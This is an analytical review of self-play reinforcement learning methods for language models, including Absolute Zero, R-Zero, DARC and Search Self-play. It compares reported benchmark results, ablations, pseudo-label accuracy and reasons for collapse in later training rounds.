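Absolute Zero concludes that larger models benefit more. That holds for mathematics, but the coding gains show no trend with model size. The 14B model also started with a lower mathematics score than the 7B model (20.2 against 23.9), so it had more room to improve. The general 14B model gained only about 8 points overall, and its score on HumanEval+ fell from 78.0 to 70.7.

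On Llama, which also produced some alarming reasoning text, training on human-written problems did slightly better than Absolute Zero, with a gain of 4.5 points. Zhao and colleagues attribute the small gain to Llama being a weaker model to begin with. Wingard, who wrote up the five-day reproduction, worries that some of the Qwen gains may have little to do with the tasks, because other researchers reported during the project that Qwen models can improve under reinforcement learning even when the rewards are spurious. The team had no time to try a model from another family.

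Their reproduction provides little evidence either way. All its tasks concerned modular inverses, such as finding the number that leaves a remainder of 1 when you multiply it by 3 and divide by 7 (the answer is 5). The team limited the size of the primes so that the model could solve about a quarter of the problems at the start. The 10-point improvement was on held-out problems, apparently of the same kind, so it doesn't show transfer to general programming or mathematics. Wingard says the original run took about 60 hours on four GPUs, and the team had neither the time nor the hardware to match that.

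### How much training the proposer adds

Zhao and colleagues tested the parts of their method by removing them one at a time. To save compute, they did this only with the general 7B model, which scored 39.8 before training.

| Version | Coding | Mathematics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| The model learns only from solving | 54.8 | 36.0 | 45.4 |
| The proposer doesn't see earlier tasks | 54.4 | 33.1 | 43.8 |
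| No induction tasks | 54.2 | 33.3 | 43.8 |
| Deduction tasks only | 54.6 | 32.0 | 43.3 |

The full method gained 7.0 points, and a version without proposer training gained 5.6. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that proposer training "may not be the most critical factor for now". They suspect that proposing and solving interfere with each other when one set of weights has to learn both.

The solver-only version removes the proposer's reward, but the current model still writes the tasks, and its proposals change as it gets better at solving. None of the five versions trains on a fixed set of puzzles, so the experiments don't show whether the curriculum has to change.

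Showing the proposer six earlier tasks seems to matter more than rewarding it. When a fixed prompt replaced these examples for deduction and abduction, the overall score fell by 3.0 points, about twice the loss from dropping proposer training. Zhao and colleagues think the examples help the proposer cover more kinds of problem. Like the main results, these are single scores, and differences of a point or two could be chance.

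The closest thing to a replication comes from *CompassPlay*, a 2026 paper that reran the Absolute Zero loop on the 7B Coder model with three random seeds, for 200 steps instead of 500. It used a somewhat different set of benchmarks and averaged the scores over the last 50 steps:

| Version | Coding | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.6 | 40.5 |
| Solver training only (one run) | 55.0 | 48.0 |
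| Solver and proposer training (three runs) | 56.9 ± 0.7 | 47.7 ± 1.1 |

In coding, training the solver alone again produced about four fifths of the gain. In mathematics, training the proposer made no measurable difference. The mathematics gains were also smaller than in the original on the shared benchmarks, possibly because training was shorter. Scores on MATH500, a set of competition problems, rose from 53.4 to 60.7, compared with 54.0 to 72.6 in the original.

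The same paper's timings show how much computing the proposer's reward takes. Measuring solve rates and computing rewards took 72 of the 163 seconds in each step, while the update took 14. The solver-only run used just as much computing because it also measured solve rates, which a solver doesn't need. Skipping that measurement could have saved up to 44% of the computing, which is a lot to use for a gain of about two points in coding.

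Other systems make proposer training look more useful. *Better LLM Reasoning via Dual-Play* (2025) froze its proposer and found that scores dropped consistently across models and benchmarks. Freezing is a harsher test because the proposer can't improve through weights it shares with the solver. The paper attributes the drop to the questions no longer growing in difficulty and variety. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) applies a similar loop to optimisation problems. Removing either proposer training or the buffer of earlier tasks lowered its scores, though removing solver training lowered them more.

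### Harder tasks and other rewards

The proposer learns something from its reward. Zhao and colleagues measured the complexity and variety of the proposed programs, and both rose during training although neither was part of the reward. Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, tested difficulty more directly. They sampled 800 deduction puzzles from different points in the training of the 7B Coder model, then had the original and trained models each attempt every puzzle eight times. Puzzles from later in training had lower solve rates. The two test models stayed the same, so the change must come from the puzzles.

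Chae and colleagues conclude that the proposer drives the improvement by supplying a varied and increasingly difficult curriculum. Their measurements show that the tasks got harder, but not that this caused the improvement. A puzzle can become harder without teaching the solver anything, for instance by requiring more arithmetic. The solver-only results also suggest that most of the improvement doesn't depend on the proposer's reward.

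They also changed that reward so that it peaks when the solver succeeds half the time:

reward = 0 if p-hat is 0 or 1, and 1 − 2 × |p-hat − 0.5| otherwise

Final validation accuracy fell by 2% with the reshaped reward. The original reward favours a true solve rate of about 26%, so the drop might be evidence for harder tasks, but it is small and has no error bars. The original reward is also high for a task with a 50% solve rate, so the two rewards differ less than you would expect from their formulas. Chae and colleagues conclude only that reshaping the reward isn't enough to improve the method.

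*CompassPlay* replaces the solve rate with an estimate of how useful each task is. It calculates the direction in which training on the task would push the solver's weights, and compares it with the direction that would help on 32 human-written mathematics problems. The closer the two directions, the higher the proposer's reward. This improved coding from 56.9 to 58.4 and mathematics from 47.7 to 50.4, though the mathematics result varied by 2.9 points between seeds. A run took 95 GPU-hours instead of 71. With 60 GPU-hours each, the two rewards gave nearly the same results, so part of the advantage comes from the extra computing. Because it uses the 32 problems, this version also no longer trains without human-made data.

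A method called SOAR trains copies of the solver on groups of tasks and rewards each group according to how much its copy improves. The *CompassPlay* reimplementation of SOAR used 109 GPU-hours for 20 steps and ended with lower scores than the untrained model in both subjects. It was a single run that departed from the original recipe in five ways, so it mostly shows how much compute the approach needs.

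### Variants that failed

An appendix by Zhao and colleagues describes several ideas they dropped, including making programs harder by building them out of earlier ones. In about half of the deduction and abduction proposals, the model had to write a new program that used one to three programs from the buffer, and a filter rejected any program that left one of them out. The model often just returned g(x), the result of the old program.

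The difficulty reward can't prevent this, because a program that only calls g is exactly as hard to predict as g. If the solver gets g right a quarter of the time, the copy earns the same high reward. Zhao and colleagues suggest running both programs and penalising a proposal whose output equals g(x), but they didn't try it.

Another experiment changed how the system chose which earlier tasks to show the proposer. Absolute Zero reports that favouring recent tasks led to "potential collapse", but gives no further detail. The system therefore kept uniform sampling. This is probably because a proposer that sees mostly its latest tasks imitates them, so its tasks become less and less varied.

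Zhao and colleagues also tried removing global variables, which are values defined outside the function, because some of them gave the solver the answer. An abduction puzzle might, for example, include the line `test_input = [4, 1]` above the function whose input the solver has to find. Removing these variables made the results worse. The researchers suggest that the proposer learned badly because its reward depended on an altered program that it hadn't written, and that a solver may still reason usefully when the answer is in view. A simpler possibility is that some functions needed the deleted variables.

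Removing comments and docstrings (the explanatory text inside a program) also caused a significant drop. The proposer can use comments to pass hints to the solver, which may make some otherwise impossible puzzles solvable. The final method therefore strips comments and global variables from the seed programs but not from later proposals. Leaked answers remain in training, but the proposer gets no reward for a puzzle that the solver always gets right because of a leak.

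Hints can also mislead the solver. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026), which trains task generators, gives examples of induction tasks that an untrained generator wrote in Absolute Zero's format. In one, the function squared the input, and the solver scored 8 out of 8. In another, the message given as a hint described a different function from the one the solver had to find, and the solver scored 0. Such a task would pass Absolute Zero's filters, which ignore the message.

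Three other changes didn't clearly help. Adding puzzles about which error a program raises took more computing without improving the scores. Explicitly rewarding complex or varied programs didn't help significantly. Starting from human-written LeetCode problems raised coding scores early on, but they levelled off at about the same point, and mathematics scores ended lower.

### Training without the execution check

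The filter on proposed tasks may matter more than any of these rewards. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) built a similar loop for predicting the output of Python programs. Accuracy rose from about 14% to 71% with an execution check like Absolute Zero's, but fell to 0.2% without it, even though the interpreter still supplied the answers. The proposer had filled the training pool with programs whose output depended on things like the random ordering of a set or the way Python displays decimals.

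Pu and colleagues repeated the test in a small artificial language whose programs always return one definite integer. Without the check, a solver trained on true answers stayed near its starting accuracy instead of collapsing, which supports their explanation.

They conclude that no reward can make up for a missing check. However, their proposer received a reward of 1 − p-hat even when every attempt failed, so it could get the maximum reward for a program with an unpredictable output. Absolute Zero gives no reward when every attempt fails. Their experiments varied the source of the correct answers but not the reward rule, so they may overstate how quickly Absolute Zero would collapse.

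### Comparing models by pass@k

Chae and colleagues also examined whether Absolute Zero teaches a model to solve new problems or makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve. They used pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. A model with a 10% chance per attempt has a pass@1 of 10%, a pass@8 of 57% and a pass@32 of 97%. To estimate it, researchers sample n answers, count the c correct ones, and calculate the share of all possible groups of k that contain a correct answer:

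pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With one correct answer out of four, pass@2 is 1 − 3/6, or 0.5.

Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@32. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 10% of the time, and training raises the success rate on one to 90% and lowers it on the other to 0%. Average pass@1 rises from 10% to 45%, but average pass@32 falls from 97% to 50%.

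Chae and colleagues found that the trained 3B and 7B Coder models did better than their base models at small k but worse at large k, on benchmarks including HumanEval+ and the AIME mathematics contests. They interpret the gains as sharpening, meaning that the model more often produces answers it could already find. The drop at large k wasn't statistically significant, though, so the results are also compatible with training that didn't change which problems the models could solve.

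### Can self-play go beyond the base model?

Chae and colleagues add a theoretical argument, adapted from earlier work on ordinary reinforcement learning, that Absolute Zero can never exceed the reach of its base model. It has five steps:

1. The proposer and the solver both start as the base model.
2. Each update multiplies the probability of an answer by a weight that depends on its reward, then rescales the results to add up to 1.
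3. Training uses no outside examples and no forced exploration, so nothing else can add probability to an answer.
4. Zero multiplied by any weight is still zero, so an answer that the base model can never give stays impossible.
5. Proposing its own tasks changes which questions the model practises on, but not how an update changes its answers to a given question.

If the base model assigns zero probability to every correct answer to a task, the trained solver will fail no matter how many times it tries.

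The logic is sound, but the limit excludes only answers that start with zero probability, and there are practically none. A language model gives every possible next word some probability, however small, and Zhao and colleagues sampled without cutting off unlikely words. Every finite answer was therefore possible from the start, unless the computer's arithmetic rounded its probability to zero.

Chae and colleagues have a version of this result for answers that are very unlikely rather than impossible. They bound the increase in these answers' total probability from one update by a constant factor, so the answers remain negligible. But the factor compounds over many updates. Even if it were only 1.02, 500 updates could multiply the probability by about 20,000, enough to raise an answer from one in a million to one in fifty. Anyone sampling a few hundred answers would call that a new ability,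 even though the answer was always possible.

The multiplication rule is also a simplification, because a neural network doesn't store a separate probability for each answer. An update changes weights that affect all its answers, including answers it has never sampled to questions it has never practised. The mathematics gains depend on this, because reweighting only the answers to practised code puzzles would leave the answers to mathematics questions unchanged.

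A weaker limit does seem real. A solver learns little from a puzzle it always fails, so it can reach a very hard one only if practice on easier puzzles first makes success likely enough to occur. Experiments would have to show whether self-proposed tasks provide that practice. Good evidence would be a set of problems that the base model fails in thousands of attempts and the trained model solves regularly. Benchmark averages could hide a few such problems if the trained model got worse on others.

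## R-Zero: a proposer and a solver with no outside checker

Absolute Zero can only set tasks whose answers a Python interpreter can compute. Huang and colleagues built R-Zero (2025, revised for ICLR 2026) for mathematics questions written in ordinary language, where no program supplies the answer. R-Zero raised the average mathematics score of all four models in the main experiments. In longer runs, though, models of every size eventually got worse, and several later papers try to explain and prevent the decline.

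### One round of training

Each round begins with five GRPO steps for the proposer while the solver stays frozen. The solver answers each new question ten times, and the most common answer becomes the pseudo-label. The proposer's reward depends on p-hat, the share of the ten answers that match the pseudo-label.

The updated proposer then writes 8,000 questions, and the solver, which hasn't changed yet, answers each one ten times. R-Zero keeps a question only if three to seven of the answers match the most common one. It then freezes the proposer and trains the solver for 15 GRPO steps on the questions it kept. An answer earns a reward of 1 if it matches the pseudo-label and 0 otherwise. The main results come from three such rounds.

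Suppose the proposer writes a counting problem whose correct answer is 15. Five of the solver's ten answers are 12, three are 15, and two are other numbers. The pseudo-label is 12 and p-hat is 0.5, so the question passes the filter, although the solver is right only 30% of the time. GRPO then makes the reasoning that leads to 12 more probable and the reasoning that leads to 15 less probable.

Here p-hat measures agreement among the solver's answers, and it equals the solve rate only when the majority answer is correct. The lower limit of three matches removes many badly posed questions, but a question with no correct answer can still pass if the number of matching guesses happens to fall within the limits.

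### Why the reward peaks at one half

The proposer's difficulty reward is

difficulty reward = 1 − 2 × |p-hat − 1/2|

| Answers that match the most common one, out of ten | Difficulty reward | Passes the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | No |
| 3 | 0.6 | Yes |
| 5 | 1 | Yes |
| 7 | 0.6 | Yes |
| 9 | 0.2 | No |
| 10 | 0 | No |

A question that gets ten different answers in ten attempts still earns a reward of 0.2, because at least one answer always matches the most common one. R-Zero's formula penalizes questions equally for being too easy or too hard, so the best true rate of agreement stays at about 50% and, unlike Absolute Zero's target, depends little on the number of attempts.

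For the repetition penalty, R-Zero compares the questions in a batch using BLEU, a measure of word overlap that researchers use to judge machine translation, and groups similar questions into clusters. The penalty is the cluster's share of the batch:

reward = max(0, difficulty reward − cluster size / batch size)

In a batch of 128, a question with a p-hat of 0.6 and 31 close variants gets a reward of 0.8 − 32/128 = 0.55. A question with no close variants loses less than 0.01.

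Huang and colleagues justify the 50% target with a result from earlier work on efficient training:

gap between the current solver and an optimal one ≥ p(1 − p) / (2β²)

The gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and β sets how strongly training favours varied answers. The right-hand side is Rutherford and colleagues' learnability score divided by a constant. That score peaks at p = 0.5, so Huang and colleagues conclude that questions with this value offer the most to learn.

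The argument is weaker than it looks, because the inequality only sets a minimum for the gap. A solver that gets a question right 10% of the time may well be further from optimal than one that gets it right half the time, even though its minimum is lower. "Optimal" also means optimal for the reward, and R-Zero rewards agreement with the vote, so an optimal solver for the counting problem above would answer 12 every time. There is little direct evidence for the target, and an Absolute Zero reward reshaped to peak at 50% did slightly worse than the original.

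### Results on Qwen3 and OctoThinker models

Huang and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models and two OctoThinker models, which are Llama 3.1 models with extra pretraining. They averaged scores on seven mathematics benchmarks and three general reasoning benchmarks. One baseline was Absolute Zero, and another trained the solver on questions from a proposer that was never updated.

| Model | Test | Before training | Absolute Zero | Untrained proposer | R-Zero |
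|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4B | Mathematics | 42.57 | 46.42 | 45.01 | 49.93 |
| | General | 26.34 | 29.33 | 28.52 | 31.15 |
| Qwen3, 8B | Mathematics | 48.64 | 52.68 | 52.10 | 53.72 |
| | General | 31.98 | 34.40 | 31.29 | 34.50 |
| OctoThinker, 3B | Mathematics | 26.64 | 27.23 | 27.51 | 29.32 |
| | General | 7.47 | 16.03 | 10.04 | 11.12 |
| OctoThinker, 8B | Mathematics | 36.41 | 36.60 | 36.98 | 38.52 |
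| | General | 11.70 | 18.40 | 21.30 | 23.00 |

R-Zero had the highest mathematics average for every model, but it trained on mathematics while Absolute Zero trained on code puzzles. On general reasoning, Absolute Zero scored about five points higher than R-Zero with the smaller OctoThinker model and nearly the same with the larger Qwen3 model.

Training the proposer seems to matter more in R-Zero than in Absolute Zero. With an untrained proposer, three of the models got only about a third of the mathematics gain, though the 8B Qwen3 model got two thirds. But R-Zero's untrained proposer is frozen, so this is a harsher test than Absolute Zero's solver-only version.

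The paper's text and tables disagree on some averages. The abstract gives the 4B Qwen3 model a gain of 6.49 points in mathematics, while the table above implies 7.36. For the 8B model, the text reports a rise from 49.18 to 54.69, while the table's figures are 48.64 and 53.72. These differences come entirely from the AIME contest scores. *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) lists the same R-Zero scores except on AIME, and its averages match those in the R-Zero paper's text.

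The figures for general reasoning differ by more, and the smaller gains are safer to quote. For the 4B model, the abstract gives a gain of 7.54 points, but the table implies 4.81. The numbers from Li and colleagues do produce 7.54, but only because their overall average counts the mathematics average as one of four scores. Li and colleagues and an appendix table in the R-Zero paper both put the untrained model at 37.38 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge and reasoning, while the main R-Zero table has 50.58. The higher figure is more likely to be right, because Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) measured 51.6 in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*. For the 8B model, the text gives a gain of 5.13 points, the project page gives 3.81 and the table implies 2.52.

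Huang and colleagues also tested the 4B model with parts of the method removed. Without the repetition penalty, its mathematics average after three rounds fell from 49.07 to 45.76. Without the filter, it fell to 47.35, and the general average fell from 31.15 to 26.69, close to the untrained model's score.

R-Zero also worked as preparation for training on human-labelled mathematics problems. The 4B model scored 2.35 points higher when it went through R-Zero first than when it trained on the labelled problems alone. In another test, removing the restriction to mathematics from the proposer's prompt made little difference to the 4B model and slightly raised the 8B model's scores on all three general benchmarks.

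### The answer key gets worse each round

To check the pseudo-labels, Huang and colleagues sampled 200 questions from each of the first three rounds and treated the answers of OpenAI's GPT-4o as correct. The solver named in the table is the version that voted on the questions before training on them.

| Round | Accuracy of the solver that voted | Accuracy of the pseudo-labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.0% | 79.0% |
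| 2 | 53.0% | 69.0% |
| 3 | 45.0% | 63.0% |

The vote is more accurate than a single answer from the solver because right answers agree, while wrong answers tend to differ. But its advantage shrank from 31 points to 18. Presumably the solver began repeating the same mistakes more often, either because the questions were harder or because earlier rounds had trained it to make some of those mistakes.

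Huang and colleagues conclude that the questions became steadily harder, because the first-round solver scored 59.0% on the first set, 53.0% on the second and 47.0% on the third. But that solver had just trained on questions from the first-round proposer, which may have inflated its first score. The untrained model, without this advantage, scored 48.0%, 52.5% and 44.0%, so the evidence that the questions became steadily harder is mixed.

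A second measurement used reference answers from Google's Gemini and covered a four-round run. Huang and colleagues also compared the usual proposer and solver with a single model that did both jobs.

| Round | Two models: mathematics score | Two models: correct labels | One model: mathematics score | One model: correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.06 | 71.0% | 47.31 | 63.4% |
| 2 | 48.44 | 56.2% | 46.95 | 46.6% |
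| 3 | 49.12 | 48.8% | 45.57 | 32.6% |
| 4 | 46.52 | 42.2% | 43.89 | 33.8% |

The two measurements differ by 14 points in the third round, so the true accuracy is uncertain, but both fall steeply. In the second measurement, more than half of the labels were wrong from the third round on.

The single model's labels were less accurate from the first round, which fits the suspicion of overconfidence. Interference between the two roles could also make the labels less accurate, because training the proposer changes the solver that votes.

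Smaller models declined sooner, and a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters peaked after the first round. When Li and colleagues ran R-Zero for five rounds, the 4B model's average mathematics score fell from 49.1 after the third round to 42.9 after the fifth, about where it had started. The 8B model ended at 53.1, well above its starting point.

### Are wrong labels the cause?

Huang and colleagues doubt that wrong labels fully explain the drop in scores. The 0.6B model's scores began to fall after the first round, when 70.6% of its labels were correct. The 4B model kept improving until the third round, when only 48.8% of its labels were correct, so training does not start to do harm at any single level of label accuracy.

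Model size also made almost no difference to label accuracy. In the first round, 69% to 71% of the labels were correct for models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and that fell to 42% to 45% by the fourth. Each proposer targets questions on which its own solver's answers are split, so a weaker solver gets easier questions and votes about as accurately as a stronger one. Label accuracy therefore can't explain why the small model declined first.

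This doesn't rule out wrong labels as the cause, because a small model may be more sensitive to them. Its questions are also easier, so a wrong label is more likely to overwrite something basic. The experiments don't test either possibility.

Huang and colleagues suggest another cause, model collapse, in which a model trained only on its own output loses variety and reinforces its biases. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) argues more broadly that such systems stagnate because they lack new learnable information, not because their rewards are poorly designed. A vote among the solver's own answers can make better use of what the solver knows, but it adds no facts from outside.

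Experiments by Pu and colleagues suggest that learning from agreement can work if a separate check ensures that the tasks are sound. In their loop for predicting the output of Python programs, they rewarded the solver for agreement among its answers instead of for matching the interpreter's. If k of 16 answers were the same, each of those answers earned k/16. When proposed programs had to pass an execution check, the model reached 67% accuracy, four points less than with the interpreter's answers. Without the check, the solver's answers soon almost always matched one another but were almost always wrong.

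With a weaker check, this problem can go unnoticed for a while. When Pu and colleagues let through 5% of the programs that failed the check, the gap between agreement and accuracy on the training tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but accuracy on the separate test held up until they let through about 40%. R-Zero is less exposed than this loop in one respect, because its labels stay fixed within a round, so the solver can't earn reward by converging on a new answer. But R-Zero doesn't guarantee that a question has exactly one answer.

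### Repetition that the penalty can't detect

Li and colleagues found evidence for a cause unrelated to labels. They had GPT-4o judge whether each new R-Zero question was equivalent to one of its three nearest neighbours from earlier rounds. The share judged equivalent rose from 71% to 84%, even though the repetition penalty fell.

The penalty misses these repeats for two reasons. It compares questions only within a batch, so the proposer can return to a type of question that earned a high reward in an earlier round. It also compares wording, and two questions that share few words can need the same pair of equations. One puzzle might give the numbers of heads and legs in a yard of chickens and rabbits, and another the numbers of vehicles and wheels in a car park.

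R-Diverse changes both parts of the penalty. A coding model translates each question into a short Python program that solves it, with names such as "chickens" replaced by variables. A second model converts the program into a list of numbers, so that programs with similar steps get similar lists. R-Diverse stores these lists from every round and penalises a new question that is close to one stored question or to the collection as a whole. It also draws 30% of the solver's training set from earlier questions.

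With these changes, the 4B model improved for five rounds and reached 52.59 in mathematics, compared with R-Zero's peak of 49.07. Removing the stored questions lowered the score to 49.62. R-Diverse still takes its labels from a vote, so the loop can improve for longer without a better source of answers. However, GPT-4o still judged 53% of its questions to be repeats at the end, down from 59%.

### R-Few: a small set of human examples

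Yu and colleagues, who include several of R-Zero's researchers, found a related problem in R-Zero's questions. A measure of the questions' variety, based on pairs of neighbouring words, fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 training steps. It later rose, but only as the questions became much longer, and longer text usually contains more distinct word pairs. Yu and colleagues think the proposer learned to make questions difficult by padding them. Padding may also have helped it avoid the repetition penalty, since extra text makes two versions of a question look less alike.

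The R-Few method adds a small sample of human-made questions with answers. The sample is 1% or 5% of WebInstruct, a collection of 232,000 questions from the web, or about 2,300 or 11,600 examples. For each new question, the proposer's prompt contains zero to five of these examples, chosen at random. The solver trains on both the proposed questions and the human examples, which get extra weight. A filter selects questions of medium difficulty from both sources.

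R-Few kept the variety and length of the questions stable. It delayed the plateau in scores but did not remove it. The labels for proposed questions still come from a vote. On the 8B model, training without proposer updates lowered scores by three points in mathematics and 1.5 in general reasoning, more than removing the difficulty filter did.

The tests don't show how the human examples help, because no ablation removes them from only the proposer's prompt or only the solver's training. The main comparison also lacks a model trained only on the 2,300 or 11,600 human examples, which would show how much of the gain requires a proposer.

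The human examples give some control over what the model learns. When Yu and colleagues drew them from a single subject, scores tended to improve most in that subject, and mathematics examples led to the broadest gains.

### DARC: a proposer that stops following the solver

Fan, Ye and Lin (2026), in *DARC*, trace the instability to the proposer's reward, which depends on a solver that keeps changing. They illustrate this with a model in which a question has a difficulty and the solver has an ability:

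solve rate = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

Suppose the solver's ability is 0 and the questions' difficulty is 0.3. The solve rate is 43%, below the 50% target, so the proposer's update makes its questions easier. Training then raises the solver's ability to 0.5. The original questions would now have a solve rate of 55%, so the proposer should have made them harder. Fan and colleagues prove that the proposer's update goes in the wrong direction whenever the questions are too hard by less than the solver's next improvement.

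The proof covers a single update, but R-Zero trains its proposer against the new solver before writing the next set of questions. So the theorem explains why the proposer lags, but not why scores should collapse. When Fan and colleagues reran R-Zero, difficulty did move back and forth. The fourth round's questions were easier than the third's for every solver, and the fifth round's were harder again. Solvers also correctly answered only about 44% of the questions aimed at them, but wrong pseudo-labels would also lower this figure, because agreement among a solver's answers would then overstate its accuracy.

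DARC separates the two kinds of training. The proposer gets a web document and a target solve rate of 80%, 50% or 20%, and it learns to write questions about the document at that level. A solver that never changes measures the difficulty:

reward = 1 − |p-hat − target|

If a judge model finds that a question isn't based on the document, the reward is −1. After this training, the proposer writes one fixed set of questions, and the solver works through it from easy to hard.

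DARC still takes its answer key from a vote, but the voting model gets the document, while the solver in training gets only the question. DARC discards questions on which the votes disagree too much. The voter and solver share the same weights, so the document is the voter's only advantage.

Fan and colleagues compared DARC with the earlier methods on nine benchmarks and took most of the other scores from Yu and colleagues. General-Reasoner is a model trained on all of WebInstruct.

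| Model | Before training | R-Zero | R-Few, 1% | DARC | General-Reasoner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4B | 41.9 | 48.2 | 49.9 | 52.2 | 54.3 |
| Qwen3, 8B | 49.9 | 53.7 | 55.1 | 56.3 | 56.0 |
| OctoThinker, 8B | 24.6 | 35.2 | – | 40.6 | – |

With 5% of WebInstruct, R-Few reached 50.7 on the 4B model and 56.7 on the 8B model, slightly beating DARC on the 8B model. DARC's scores rose steadily during training, without the decline seen in R-Zero. This may be partly because DARC has no repeated rounds in which errors could build up.

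The document improves the answer key only slightly. When Fan and colleagues compared answers with and without the document on questions where the two differed, the 4B model did better with it only 50.9% of the time on average. The result was worse with long documents. Replacing the document-based labels with an ordinary vote lowered the final score by 1.7 points in mathematics and 0.5 in general reasoning. Some of DARC's gain comes from the text itself. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same documents, with no questions, raised the 4B model's mathematics average by 9.8 points, compared with 13.6 for DARC. On the 8B model the gains were 2.2 and 7.8 points, so the questions mattered more there.

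DARC also gives some evidence that a proposer may not need to track the solver it writes questions for. Fan and colleagues trained the 8B model on questions from the 4B model's proposer, which had learned to match the 4B model's abilities. The 8B model scored 70.9 in mathematics and 37.5 in general reasoning, compared with 71.1 and 37.8 when it trained on questions from its own proposer.

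## Questions drawn from documents and web search

DARC lets a model read a document before it votes on an answer. Several other systems take the answer from a text. The proposer reads a document, or starts from a known fact, and writes a question with a definite answer. The solver answers without seeing the text and earns a reward if its answer matches the proposer's. Because the text supplies the reference answer, as the Python interpreter does in Absolute Zero, these systems can train on questions about history, geography or medicine, whose answers no program can compute.

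### Why the proposer sees more than the solver

R-Zero has to rely on a vote because its proposer often can't answer its own hard questions. Drawing questions from a text solves this problem because reading an answer is much easier than finding it. For example, a model that has no information about Castle Drogo, in Devon, can read that Edwin Lutyens designed it, then write a question about the castle's architect that the model couldn't have answered before.

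Unequal access to the source text also helps separate hard questions from bad ones. If a model can't answer a question even with the text, the question is probably faulty. If it can answer with the text but not without it, the question is probably sound, and the solver still has something to learn about recalling, inferring or searching for facts.

SPICE uses the simplest version of this design. Its proposer reads an unlabelled document and writes a question and its answer, and its solver sees only the question. The proposer gets the highest reward for questions of medium difficulty.

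A text is still a weaker checker than an interpreter, because a badly worded question can have correct answers that the text never mentions.

### Search Self-play: working backwards from an answer

*Search Self-play*, from researchers at Alibaba, trains one model as both proposer and solver. The proposer gets an answer and the number of searches a solver should need to reach it, and can search a 2018 copy of Wikipedia.

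In one published example, the answer was "Castle Drogo". The proposer found that Lutyens designed the castle, then that he and the gardener Gertrude Jekyll laid out the garden at Hestercombe House. It asked for the 20th-century castle in Devon designed by the architect who created that garden with Jekyll. The solver searched for the garden's architect, then for castles he had designed in Devon, and found the answer.

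Every question has to pass two filters before the solver trains on it. The first uses simple rules to reject questions that are empty or very short, that contain the answer, or that the proposer wrote without searching. The second gives a model the question and everything the proposer's searches returned, but no search engine, and discards the question if the model can't produce the original answer.

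The solver then makes five attempts at each remaining question with the search engine, and a language model judges whether each answer matches the original. The proposer's reward is

reward = 1 − p-hat

Unlike Absolute Zero's reward, this one doesn't drop to zero when every attempt fails, so the proposer earns the highest reward for a question that passes the filters but that the solver never answers correctly.

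The reward can be read as a form of regret, with the model that has the documents as the reference agent. That model scores 1 on every question that passes the filter, so the proposer's reward is the reference agent's score minus the solver's average. In a maze, the solver and the reference agent have the same information. Here the reference agent may succeed because of information the solver cannot get, in which case regret stays high however much the solver trains.

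The method relies on some human-written material, although it is described as working "without any supervision". The 50,000 starting answers come from public question-answering datasets, and the proposer's prompt includes three example questions. By default, a 32-billion-parameter model does the document check, even when the model being trained has only 7 billion parameters.

### What the experiments found

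The researchers tested each model on seven sets of questions. Three mostly need a single fact, and four need a chain of facts. The average score of the 7B Qwen2.5 base model rose from 22.3 to 48.7. Some of that rise probably came from learning to follow instructions and use the search tool, because the instruction-tuned version started at 41.5 and reached 49.5. A 32B model rose from 55.1 to 58.5.

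Human-written questions still produced a better 7B model. Search-R1, which other researchers trained on such questions, scored 53.9 before self-play. Search Self-play raised that to 55.7, so it could also improve models already trained on human-written questions.

Training both roles mattered more than it did in Absolute Zero. With the instruction-tuned 7B model, training only the solver gave 44.2, about a third of the full gain, and training only the proposer gave 41.7. The solver trained with a fixed proposer soon got about 90% of its questions right, and its test scores rose and then fell.

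Removing the document check from the full method also lowered the same model's scores substantially, from 60.0 to 49.5 on single-fact questions and from 41.6 to 36.7 on chains.

The check rejects many questions, though the share that passed rose from near zero to about half as the 7B base model trained. The system fills the gaps with earlier valid questions. The average score was 48.7 when the system cleared its stored questions every ten steps and 44.4 when it kept them all, probably because the solver then practised the same ones too often.

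### Dr. Zero: questions with one to four steps

*Dr. Zero* (Yue, Upasani and colleagues, 2026) removes the list of starting answers. Its proposer gets a document and a number of "hops", the links in a chain of facts. For a three-hop question, it picks something mentioned in the document, searches for a related fact, then searches for a fact related to that one. The last fact becomes the answer, and the question names only the starting point. By default, 40% of the questions have one hop, 30% two, 20% three and 10% four.

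As in R-Zero, the proposer and solver are separate copies that train in turn. If k of the solver's n attempts match the proposer's answer, the proposer's difficulty reward is

difficulty reward = (n − k) / (n − 1) if k is between 1 and n − 1, and 0 otherwise

With five attempts, one match earns 1, two earn 0.75 and four earn 0.25. This is Absolute Zero's reward multiplied by 5/4, so the expected reward is 1.25 × (q − q⁵), where q is the failure rate. The expected reward peaks at 0.67, when the true solve rate is about 33%. The proposer can earn up to 0.5 more for following the required format.

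Questions with more hops are usually harder, so comparing their rewards directly with those for one-hop questions would be misleading. Yue and colleagues instead compare each reward with the average for questions that have the same number of hops, much as Absolute Zero keeps separate averages for its task types. Their method needs one question per document and five attempts to answer it, whereas standard GRPO in their setup needed four questions and 16 attempts. This cut proposer training from 84.6 to 33.3 GPU-hours per round. The 3B model's final average was about the same (32.6 against 32.0), though it did worse on three of the four multi-hop question sets.

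The researchers trained 3B and 7B Qwen2.5 models and tested them on the same seven benchmarks. They counted only exact matches as correct, so their scores aren't comparable with those of Search Self-play, which used a language model to judge answers.

| Method | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting without training | 13.4 | 18.1 |
| R-Zero with a search tool added | 25.6 | – |
| Search-R1, trained on human questions | 32.7 | 38.4 |
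| Dr. Zero | 32.6 | 37.2 |

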